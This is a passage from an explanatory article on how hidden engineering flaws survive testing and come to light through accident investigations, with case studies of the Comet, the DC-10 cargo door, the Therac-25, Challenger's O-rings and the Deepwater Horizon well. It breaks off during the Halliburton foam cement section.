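# Accidents and their investigations as the first revelation of hidden engineering flaws

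## How a hidden flaw outlasts testing, and who investigates after an accident

A hidden flaw is a design or manufacturing fault in a product already in use that its users do not know about, whether or not anyone at the maker does. Airliners, cars, medical machines and oil rigs have all carried such flaws after passing their tests and winning official approval, and in many of the best-documented cases the public learned of the fault only after it had killed someone. Investigators then often found evidence of the fault already on file at the company or the regulator, where insiders (employees, contractors, and inspectors doing work delegated by a regulator) had seen some of it. Deaths often come first because tests on any scale a maker can afford can miss rare faults, and because outsiders seldom have the right or a reason to read a company's files until an accident happens.

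### What a clean run of tests can prove

Suppose a manufacturer fires n airbag inflators, the metal canisters whose burning propellant fills an airbag with gas, and none ruptures. The true failure rate might be zero, or it might be too low for n tests to reveal. At 95% confidence, it could be as high as about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

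If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate, because at any higher rate all n tests would pass less than one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. The approximation is good above 30 tests, and even at 20 it gives 15 per cent, compared with an exact figure of 14.

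If 10,000 inflator tests produce no ruptures, the rupture rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 ruptures in a million deployments. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a rupture, and each test uses up an inflator. Even if only one inflator in 100,000 were bad, a million deployments would produce about ten ruptures, and 10,000 tests would miss the flaw about nine times in ten.

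Surgeons had the same problem with much smaller numbers. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gall-bladder operations, none of which had reported a major vascular injury that led to the loss of a limb or life. Depending on the series, the data could not rule out a rate of 4 in 1,000 or of 12 in 100.

Statisticians have two complaints about the rule. First, it ignores what engineers already know, for instance from similar designs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including that knowledge in the estimate, since a bound chosen for caution can mislead when used in a later decision. Second, the pessimism compounds when several bounds are combined, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose an assembly fails if any one of its ten components fails, and each component has passed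 all of its 10,000 tests. Adding the ten bounds gives 30 failures in 10,000 for the assembly, although the ten clean runs together support a bound of 3 in 10,000.

Both complaints suggest that the rule is too pessimistic. A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes the tests resemble use, which can make it too optimistic. Years of heat and moisture degraded the propellant in inflators made by the Japanese supplier Takata, and no number of tests on new units can reveal a fault that develops with age. Similarly, a program may fail every time it receives a certain combination of inputs and never otherwise, so 10,000 test runs without that combination would not reveal the fault.

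### Four states of knowledge

The first sign of a rare fault is therefore likely to come from use, as a complaint, a returned part or an odd instrument reading. What happens next depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Accident investigators who want to know more than the physical cause have to work out who had which information beforehand, and the answer falls into one of four categories.

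| State of knowledge | Documents that would show it | Why they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew | Test logs, complaint files and failure analyses with no trace of the fault before the accident | An empty file may mean that nobody looked, or that somebody removed the contents |
| Fragments, held by people who did not combine them | Records of the same fault in separate places, such as a warranty claim in one office and a laboratory result in another, with no common recipient | The pattern looks obvious once an investigator has laid the papers side by side |
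| Known and judged acceptable | A risk assessment, waiver or set of minutes that describes the fault, gives a reason for living with it and bears a signature | The reason may have been sound on the figures then available |
| Known and concealed | Two versions of one fact, such as an internal test result and a different figure in the report to a customer or regulator; an instruction to alter or withhold data | A mismatch alone may be a clerical error, and proof of intent usually needs a message or a witness |

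One company can be in several of these states at once. A test engineer may know of the fault while the head of the division has half the evidence and the chief executive has heard nothing. Whether a risk was accepted or concealed also depends on who was told about it. A manager may sincerely judge a risk tolerable and still leave the regulator with a false picture of it.

Preventing further accidents requires a different remedy in each case. Better tests help when nobody knew about the flaw. When knowledge of it was scattered, someone needs the job of collecting the pieces. If managers knew and accepted the risk, an outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval might have stopped them. If people concealed the flaw, the remedies are penalties and protection for whistleblowers.

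### Turner's incubation period

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner examined how a company can hold the evidence of a flaw for years without seeing it. He started from public inquiries into three disasters, which he compared in an earlier article, *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976).

*Barry Turner*, a retrospective, describes the six stages of Turner's model. At first, an organisation has accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. During the incubation period that follows, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people miss or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes the gap in the defences, and the disaster follows at once. Rescuers and managers improvise. Finally, inquiries and their recommendations bring the official beliefs into line with what happened.

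He grouped the overlooked events by why people missed them. Rigid assumptions hide some, especially when a more visible problem draws attention away or the warning is a complaint from an outsider. People miss others because the situation is complicated and the information is noisy or spread among many people. Breaches of precautions can go unnoticed if the rules are out of date or staff do not know them. People who do see the danger growing may play it down because they are reluctant to fear the worst.

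Turner's model mostly describes fragments of information that nobody combined. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) also emphasises information, describing warning signals that people filter out or fail to recognise, while *Drifting into failure* (Pruchnicki and Dekker, 2013) treats incubation as a gradual rise in risk. Turner's model also partly covers faults that people know about and accept. Here it is close to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm. The model fits deliberate concealment less well, since a person who falsifies a test result has noticed the problem. Turner did write, however, that powerful organisations can decide which hazards count as real, which makes it hard for dissenters with less standing to get a hearing.

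Incubation is easy to find after an accident, and Turner himself cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) traced some disasters to unexpected interactions among small failures, raised the related problem that investigators examine systems that failed but not those with the same characteristics that did not. Twenty ignored warnings before an explosion look damning, but their significance depends on how many plants ignored twenty warnings and never exploded, and accident reports rarely include that number.

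### Safety boards

A safety investigation looks for the causes of an accident to prevent a repeat, and does not assign legal blame. In civil aviation, these investigations follow a worldwide code, *Annex 13* (2024), which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted in 1951. The state where an accident happens must open an investigation, under an authority independent of its aviation regulator. The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint a representative, and the last two may also bring advisers proposed by the manufacturer. These advisers know the aircraft best, but they work for the company that the findings could hurt most. They must hand over all relevant information and may not disclose the investigation's progress without consent.

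Under Annex 13, states must ensure that investigators have unrestricted access to evidence without delay, and the investigator in charge controls the wreckage and flight recorders. In practice, national law determines how far these powers extend, because a state may notify ICAO that it departs from a standard. The state in charge of the investigation can recommend preventive action at any stage. Its preliminary report is due within 30 days. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the state may keep this report confidential, though the current edition of the annex recommends publishing it when an accident has drawn heightened public attention. The state must publish the final report as soon as possible, within twelve months if it can. If the report takes longer, the state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

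The American counterpart is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also covers railways, roads, shipping, pipelines and, since 2022, commercial space flight. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because an accident may expose failings in the department's own regulation, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board can subpoena witnesses and records, and it publishes its findings with a probable cause, but it cannot order a manufacturer or a regulator to change anything. By its own count, recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed.

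Aviation investigators can open an investigation even when no one has died. Annex 13 counts an event that causes severe structural damage as an accident, and a "serious incident" differs from an accident only in its result. Eight people had minor injuries when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in January 2024, and the NTSB found that four bolts had been missing since before the plane was delivered.

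ICAO requires a safety investigation to be separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. Cockpit recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions may not be used for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. Without this protection, pilots, mechanics and engineers might stop talking openly for fear that their words would be used in court, and later investigators would learn less.

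American law applies the principle in court by barring the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages over a matter the report mentions, according to the statute's text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing service. A companion rule, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §1154*, prevents litigants from obtaining unreleased cockpit-recorder transcripts through discovery unless a judge allows it. The board's regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) add a second purpose, to preserve the board's impartiality. Lawyers still dispute how much the law excludes. A law firm's guide, *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court*, says that at most the factual portions are admissible. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a federal court in Washington state threw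 out a report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it.

A drawback of this separation is that investigators who assign no blame have little reason to settle whether a manager hid a fault or sincerely thought it tolerable. Answers tend to come from documents or testimony obtained by subpoena, court order or a legislature's formal demand.

### Regulators, legislators, courts and reporters

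The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the main body that investigates defects in cars sold in the United States, and it also writes vehicle safety standards. Drivers send it complaints, and a 2000 law requires manufacturers to send it regular data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. It can demand records and written answers under oath, seek fines and order a recall. A manufacturer that determines that its product has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, so the date on which a company "knew" has direct legal consequences. NHTSA publishes complaints, recall notices and much of its investigation files, except material it accepts as a trade secret. It handles both safety investigation and enforcement, so it can question an engineer and also penalise the engineer's employer. It is not well placed to examine its own mistakes, which was the argument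 for moving the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, where NHTSA remains.

Congressional committees can examine the company and the regulator together. They can subpoena documents and witnesses, and anyone who refuses risks a contempt charge, although witnesses may still invoke their constitutional right against self-incrimination. The committees publish hearing transcripts, staff reports and sometimes internal e-mails that the company considers confidential. Part of their purpose is to assign blame, and members and staff choose what to release, so the public may see a striking e-mail without the rest of its thread.

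A presidential commission usually has a broader mandate and a deadline of months. The president appoints its members, often a mix of scientists and former officials, and they publish a single report on causes and reforms. The commission has no subpoena power unless Congress grants it, and the one that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster had none. It may criticise companies and agencies by name, but it does not decide who is liable.

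Civil lawsuits reach deeper into company files. In American courts, each side must hand over relevant documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath before trial, a stage called discovery, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Because the NTSB's conclusions are inadmissible, families suing over a crash have to prove their case from original records, and their lawyers may find papers that a safety board had no reason to seek. These papers may never become public, because judges often grant protective orders that keep them confidential, and a settlement can end the case before trial. Plaintiffs in later accidents may then have to gather the same evidence again.

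Prosecutors have the strongest tools, including search warrants and grand-jury subpoenas, but also the heaviest burden of proof. They must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, for many offences, show what a person knew or intended, so they focus on concealment. Grand-jury material is secret by default, but the public sees indictments, trial evidence and the agreed statements of facts that accompany many corporate settlements. These statements carry weight because they are admissions, but the company's lawyers negotiate the wording, and they may cover only the conduct that the charge requires.

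Reporters cannot force anyone to talk or hand over documents. They rely on willing insiders, court filings and requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies but not private companies and exempts trade secrets. They can publish a leaked memo the day they verify it, while families are still waiting for a preliminary report. But the memo may be one page of a file that can be obtained only by subpoena, and the source may lose their job for talking.

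## Comet, DC-10, Therac-25 and Challenger, 1954 to 1987

In the first four months of 1954, two examples of the de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, broke up in the air. Investigators found the flaw by wearing out another Comet in a tank of water, with no leaked memo or whistleblower to guide them. Paper records played a larger part in the later cases of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10's cargo door, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and the space shuttle Challenger.

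### The Comet in the water tank

Comets cruised at about 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time. The pressure in the cabin was up to 8.25 pounds per square inch above that of the outside air, a difference about 50 percent greater than usual. This stretched the cabin's aluminium skin on every flight, and the skin relaxed on the way down. Metal that can carry a large steady load may crack after thousands of smaller ones, which engineers call fatigue.

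British rules required a cabin to show no lasting deformation at one and a third times its working pressure and not to burst below twice that pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested two sections to twice the working pressure. Its engineers believed that a cabin unharmed by that test would not fail by fatigue in service, as did the Air Registration Board, which vetted British aircraft, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955).

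By 1953 specialists were less sure, and the board proposed a test of 15,000 pressure cycles. De Havilland pressurised a test section, which it had already overloaded, some 16,000 more times. Counting earlier tests, the skin failed at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles. At the time, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the company planned for 10,000, so its engineers took the result as proof of an ample margin.

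On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights. A committee from the airline, the maker and the board thought fire was the most likely cause. It also looked at fatigue in the wing, but did not suspect the main structure of the cabin. Comets went back into service on 23 March after many modifications, with the cause still unknown. Sixteen days later G-ALYY broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

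The government withdrew the Comet's certificate and gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, whose director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin. Engineers built a tank around G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. They filled both cabin and tank with water, then pumped extra water into the cabin to simulate each flight. Had they used air, a failure would have been equivalent to a 500-pound bomb exploding and would have destroyed the evidence. About every 1,000 flights they raised the pressure by a third as a proving test. During one of these tests the cabin split, starting at the corner of a window.

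| Cabin | Pressure cycles before failure | Highest earlier pressure, as a multiple of working pressure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | about 18,000 | 2 |
| G-ALYU, in the Farnborough tank | 3,060 (1,230 in flight, 1,830 in the tank) | 1⅓ |
| G-ALYP, near Elba | 1,290 | 1⅓ |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 900 | 1⅓ |

The overload probably accounts for much of the gap between 18,000 cycles and 3,060. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. Strain gauges on G-ALYU indicated about 43,000 at the edge. With flight and gust loads added, the stress reached 70 per cent of what would break the metal in a single pull. At twice the working pressure, the metal in these small areas stretched permanently, and afterwards it carried less stress at normal pressure. Engineers call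 this cold-working, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* identifies it as the reason the test gave a misleading result. De Havilland had measured fatigue life on a cabin that the overload had already toughened, and no Comet in service had had the same treatment. From 1956 British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

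The tank test showed that a Comet cabin could fail early, but Farnborough needed wreckage to show that G-ALYP's had. Its staff dropped wooden models from a balloon to learn how a broken Comet would fall, and extended the seabed search back along the flight path. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two windows for direction-finding aerials. Experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of one window, and the court of inquiry, under Lord Cohen, thought the break had probably begun there.

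Walter Tye, the board's chief technical officer, was not entirely convinced that fatigue was the cause. He argued that if 3,000 flights was a fair average life, two aircraft were unlikely to both fail at around 1,000. Percy Walker of Farnborough replied that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by a factor of nine or more, while those of the three Comets differed by a factor of little more than three. He also thought that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal only 2,500 in service, because the test left out vibration and landing loads. Tye could not name another cause that Farnborough had overlooked, and the court accepted fatigue as the cause at Elba. Salvage teams could not raise the Naples wreckage, so the court could give no positive answer about the cause of that accident, as the transport minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955).

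Later work has supported the court. In *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, the metallurgist Paul Withey (2019) applied a law that engineers did not have until 1963, which gives a crack's growth per cycle as da/dN = A(ΔK)^m. Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of cycles, ΔK is a measure of the stress range at the crack's tip, and A and m are constants of the material. Using cracks from the old tank tests, he put m at 5 and calculated a life of 1,272 flights for G-ALYP, which had flown 1,290. Such calculations depend heavily on the size of the starting crack, so the close match matters less than the finding that a tiny manufacturing defect was enough to cause the failure.

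Of the four states of knowledge, "nobody knew" fits the Comet best. The crack at a window corner in 1953 was an early sign of the flaw, but it seemed reassuring because it had appeared only after 18,000 cycles. The court found no negligence, and nobody at the inquiry suggested that any party had wilfully taken unnecessary risks. A 2002 Channel 4 documentary did make that accusation, citing secret letters that supposedly warned de Havilland of fatigue in the fuselage. In *TV probe into Comet crashes 'wilfully untrue'*, Raymond Snoddy (2002) reported that Mike Ramsden, a former de Havilland apprentice, disputed this because he believed the letters concerned the wing. The producer disagreed, and Ramsden had not received copies of the letters.

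The decision to resume flights in March 1954 is harder to defend. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, knew that no one had satisfactorily explained the Elba crash. It wrote that it could not rule out a cause common to that crash and an earlier Comet crash near Calcutta, but still recommended returning the Comet to service.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The warning about the DC-10 came from an accident that killed nobody. The rear cargo door of this wide-bodied American jet opened outwards, so its latches had to hold it shut against the pressure of the air inside. An electric actuator drove the latches around fixed spools on the door frame until they passed a dead-centre point, beyond which the pressure would keep them closed. A baggage handler then pulled down an outside handle, which moved locking pins into place behind the latches and closed a small vent in the door.

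If the latches stopped short, the pins were supposed to jam against them, keeping the handle up and the vent open so that the aircraft could not build up pressure. But the linkage between the handle and the pins could bend, so a handler who pushed hard enough could stow the handle and shut the vent with the pins out of place. The cockpit warning light would then go out.

An American Airlines DC-10 lost a cargo door near Windsor, Ontario, on 12 June 1972, at about 11,750 feet, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973). Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above partly collapsed the floor, which carried control cables to the tail. The pilots had enough control left to land at Detroit, and all 67 people aboard survived.

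The NTSB (1972) wrote to the head of the FAA, John Shaffer, before it knew why the latches had not closed fully. The board was more worried that the safety features had not prevented the aircraft from leaving with an unlocked door. It recommended a lock that nobody could close unless the pins were fully engaged, and vents to relieve the pressure on the cabin floor.

The FAA would normally have responded with an airworthiness directive, a public order with the force of law. Shaffer instead made what became known as a gentleman's agreement with McDonnell Douglas, under which the company would fix the door through service bulletins, which go only to owners of the aircraft. According to *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article, a directive would have drawn attention to the fault and helped McDonnell Douglas's rival Lockheed, and the FAA's charter at the time required it to promote aviation as well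 as regulate it. The NTSB (1974) later listed the bulletins, one of which was dated 30 May 1972, almost two weeks before the Windsor accident.

About two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate, a senior engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the doors, wrote to his superior, J. B. Hurt. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* summarises the memo. Applegate wrote that the door had been getting steadily less safe, and that ground tests had already shown how vulnerable the aircraft was if the hold lost pressure. He expected cargo doors to come open in the years of service ahead, usually with the loss of the aircraft. He wanted changes to the floor as well as the door. Convair's managers mostly worried about who would pay rather than disputing the engineering. The memo did not reach the FAA, and it became public only through the litigation that followed the next accident.

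On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door shortly after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed and cut the control cables, and the crash killed all 346 people aboard. According to the FAA, investigators found that a badly adjusted lock tube and a bent link allowed the vent on a door in the same condition to close without excessive force. The handler who had shut the door said he had noticed nothing unusual. Factory records showed that McDonnell Douglas had fitted a plate to stiffen the linkage before delivery, but the French investigators found that the plate was missing.

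Three days after the crash, the FAA made the 1972 bulletins mandatory. The later *74-08-04 McDonnell Douglas* (1975) directive, in its amended form, barred DC-10s from flying until operators had added inspection ports and placards to the doors and checked how the doors worked. The NTSB had asked for a way to relieve pressure on the floor in 1972, but the FAA did not order changes to the floors of wide-bodied jets until 1975.

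The FAA and McDonnell Douglas knew of the flaw and accepted it, assuming that the bulletins would deal with it. A directive would have been public and enforceable, and the airlines would have had to account for their compliance, though defenders of the FAA and McDonnell Douglas can point out that it would also have relied on modifications, which the Paris aircraft's papers showed as done. The missing plate could mean either falsified records or careless inspection, and no inquiry proved intent. Applegate may have written his memo as an engineer predicting a crash or as an employee of a subcontractor that feared liability, but neither motive makes the prediction less accurate. Regulators faced a comparable choice when they kept the Boeing 737 MAX in service after its first fatal crash in October 2018.

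### The Therac-25 and the eight-second window

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by the government-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents as a whole. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), reconstructs them from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

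The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment used an electron beam about a hundred times stronger, aimed at a metal target that absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable set for electrons, it hit the patient at nearly full strength. Earlier models had independent electrical circuits to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 AECL relied mostly on software.

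The Therac-25 injured two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986 because of a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program act in a certain order. An operator typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription was for electrons, moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen. Meanwhile, another part of the program had started setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. The program should have checked for edits throughout that time, but after setting the first magnet it cleared the flag that triggered the check. A fast typist could therefore correct the screen and the turntable without correcting the beam. The machine displayed only "Malfunction 54", an error that AECL's manual did not explain.

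After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine, could not reproduce the error and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. They also told the hospital that they knew of no other overdoses, although the company had heard of several. After one in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it had blamed a faulty microswitch on the turntable without ever reproducing the failure, and claimed that its repair made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. After a patient in Yakima, Washington, suffered unexplained burns, AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused them. In its safety analysis, which left out software errors, the company estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* connects that omission with the later habit of looking for faults only in the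 hardware.

The second patient at Tyler received his overdose on 11 April 1986, four days after the Therac-25 returned to use. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, shut it down and sat with the operator, who remembered what she had typed. They re-entered the prescription and her correction to it until the error appeared, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it at first because they typed too slowly. Once Hager explained the timing, they measured a dose of about 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, compared with the 180 rads prescribed for the first Tyler patient.

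AECL then advised hospitals to take the cap off the "up" key and tape over the contacts, so that operators could not go back to edit. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective in May 1986 and asked for a proper correction. While the company was still revising its plan, a sixth patient received an overdose at Yakima in January 1987 because of a different bug. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position. The counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that instant, the beam could come on with the turntable out of place.

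The Tyler bug was also in the software of an earlier model, the Therac-20. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that students using the machine often blew fuses and tripped breakers. The machine's protective circuits had been stopping the same kind of overdose, so the bug had done no visible harm.

At least until the Tyler accidents, AECL seems to have had fragments of evidence that nobody combined. Each hospital saw one strange injury, while the company received all the reports and treated them as unrelated. It is uncertain whether the company deliberately concealed what it knew. Its assurance that it knew of no other overdoses was false by March 1986, but Leveson and Turner's sources do not establish whether the people who gave it had seen the Hamilton file or the lawsuit from the first accident, in Georgia. Leveson and Turner also caution against drawing too narrow a lesson,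 because coding errors were an unusual cause and most computer-related accidents stem from mistakes in the requirements. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson adds that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them too.

### Challenger's O-rings

NASA and its contractor had been filing reports about the design fault in the space shuttle's boosters for years before the Challenger accident. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster.

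The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster's casing in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. When the booster ignited, the pressure inside made the casing bulge and the joints open slightly. The compressed rings had to spring back within a fraction of a second to keep the gap sealed, but cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F never lost contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Thiokol sent these results to NASA in August 1985.

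Hot gas had already damaged O-rings on several flights, most seriously in January 1985 on the coldest launch yet, when the joint was at 53°F. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned the company's vice-president for engineering in a memo that failure would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order – loss of human life". He asked for a dedicated team to work on the seals. Thiokol formed one, but Boisjoly complained that it lacked people and support. NASA had already classed the joint as a part whose failure would destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA, placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for every later flight.

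On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the morning, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA and advised against launching below 53°F. Mulloy objected that NASA had never set such a limit. Gas had also escaped past a ring on a launch at 75°F, which weakened the engineers' case. Thiokol asked for a break, during which the senior manager, Jerald Mason, told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted, without the engineers, to launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. The commission estimated that the joint was at about 28°F when it failed.

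The public learned of the seal problem within two weeks, when *The New York Times* published an internal NASA memo about it. At a closed session of the commission the next day, McDonald stood up and disclosed that Thiokol had first advised against the launch. Boisjoly later gave the commission his own papers. Without McDonald and Boisjoly, the investigators would still have had the wreckage, the photographs of smoke at the joint and the old damage reports, but they might have taken much longer to learn of the argument the night before the launch.

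Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission who famously dipped a piece of O-ring in iced water on television, asked in an appendix to the report how likely NASA thought it was to lose a shuttle. Working engineers estimated about 1 in 100, while managers estimated 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he wrote, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The managers' confidence rested partly on 24 successful launches, but by the rule of three that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 12 per cent. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two ended in disaster.

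Could anyone have calculated the risk that night? Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley tried to, in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle: Pre-Challenger Prediction of Failure* (1989). They used the 23 earlier launches from which NASA had recovered the boosters, and fitted a logistic regression, a model in which the log-odds of an event change in a straight line with another quantity. With p as the chance that hot gas damages a given primary O-ring and t as the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their estimate was

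log(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t.

At 31°F the right-hand side is about 1.5, so p is about 0.82, and the expected number of damaged primary rings in the six main joints is close to five. For the shuttle to be lost, gas must also get past the first ring and then past the backup, so the three statisticians estimated the chance of each further step. They found at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F, compared with at least 2 per cent at 60°F. If the six joints fail independently, 13 per cent overall means about 2.3 per cent for each.

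The calculation depends on including the flights with no damage. The teleconference debate focused on flights that had shown problems, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Counting every flight, the commission found damage on all four launches below 65°F and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. But 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, so the 13 per cent is an extrapolation, and it was calculated after the accident had shown which variable to study. The graphic designer Edward Tufte later blamed Thiokol's engineers for failing to draw the chart that would have made their case. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte had confused air temperature with ring temperature, and that the engineers did not have all the data he wanted them to plot.

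The faulty joint clearly belongs in the "known and judged acceptable" category, since officials had signed waivers for it. The effect of cold is harder to classify, because Thiokol had test results and a few damaged rings but no agreed limit. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the engineers' objections, because Mulloy and his superior at the Marshall Space Flight Center did not pass them on. The Rogers Commission therefore stressed failures of communication. In its October 1986 report, the House Committee on Science and Technology disagreed and blamed years of poor technical judgement by senior people at NASA and its contractors. Vaughan, who interviewed many of them, attributed the launch decision more to accepted routine than to rule-breaking.

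## Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and leading to the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The rig had almost finished work on a well called Macondo, in about 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. BP designed the well and directed the work, Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. Sperry Drilling, a Halliburton subsidiary, provided additional staff to monitor the instruments. Three companies held different pieces of the evidence at Macondo, some of it less than a week old, whereas the warnings about Challenger's O-rings had gone to NASA and one contractor over several years.

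### The well and its barriers

The Macondo well reached oil and gas about 13,000 feet below the seabed. During drilling, a heavy fluid called mud filled the well and the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig. The mud's weight kept the oil and gas in the rock. The Deepwater Horizon's last task was to secure the well and leave, so that a cheaper rig could later prepare it for production. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater.

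BP planned to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level, which was 3,300 feet below the seabed. The mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon, and seawater weighs 8.6. A fluid exerts 0.052 pounds per square inch (psi) per foot of depth for each pound per gallon of density, so the change would lower the pressure at the bottom of the well by 0.052 × (14 − 8.6) × 8,367, or about 2,350 psi. The oil and gas would then be at a higher pressure than the fluid above them.

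Safety at the well depended on four things. Cement at the bottom had to keep the oil and gas out. The crew could check the cement with a negative-pressure test, which deliberately lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. If the cement failed later, people watching the flow and pressure readings might notice oil and gas entering the well, which drillers call a kick. The last defence was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed that could close around the drill pipe or cut through it.

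The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), written by the legal staff of the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, explains why BP's plan relied unusually heavily on the cement. BP wanted the Deepwater Horizon to fit a lockdown sleeve, which holds the top of the well's inner pipe in place, because this would save 5.5 days of rig time and more than $2 million. Fitting the sleeve took 100,000 pounds of force, which BP's engineers chose to supply by hanging about 3,000 feet of pipe underneath. To make room for the pipe, they moved the next cement plug down to 3,300 feet below the seabed. Regulations set a limit of 1,000 feet, but the Minerals Management Service gave permission. The engineers also wanted to set the plug in seawater, so the crew had to remove the mud before a second barrier was in the well.

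The procedure went through at least four versions in nine days. When Brian Morel, a BP drilling engineer, asked his colleagues whether anyone objected to setting the deep plug in seawater, the senior engineer Mark Hafle replied, "Seems ok to me." The commission's staff found no formal risk assessment of the changes. BP disputed the staff's criticism and argued that the procedure was necessary.

### Halliburton's four foam tests

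From February 2010, BP and Halliburton planned to mix nitrogen bubbles into the cement for the bottom of the well, lowering its density from 16.7 pounds per gallon to 14.5. Morel had suggested this because foamed cement might be stronger over the life of the well. In early April the well lost mud into the fragile rock, which strengthened the case for foam because heavier cement might have cracked the rock again. The bubbles have to stay small and evenly spread until the cement sets, because if they merge or escape, the cement may let oil and gas through.

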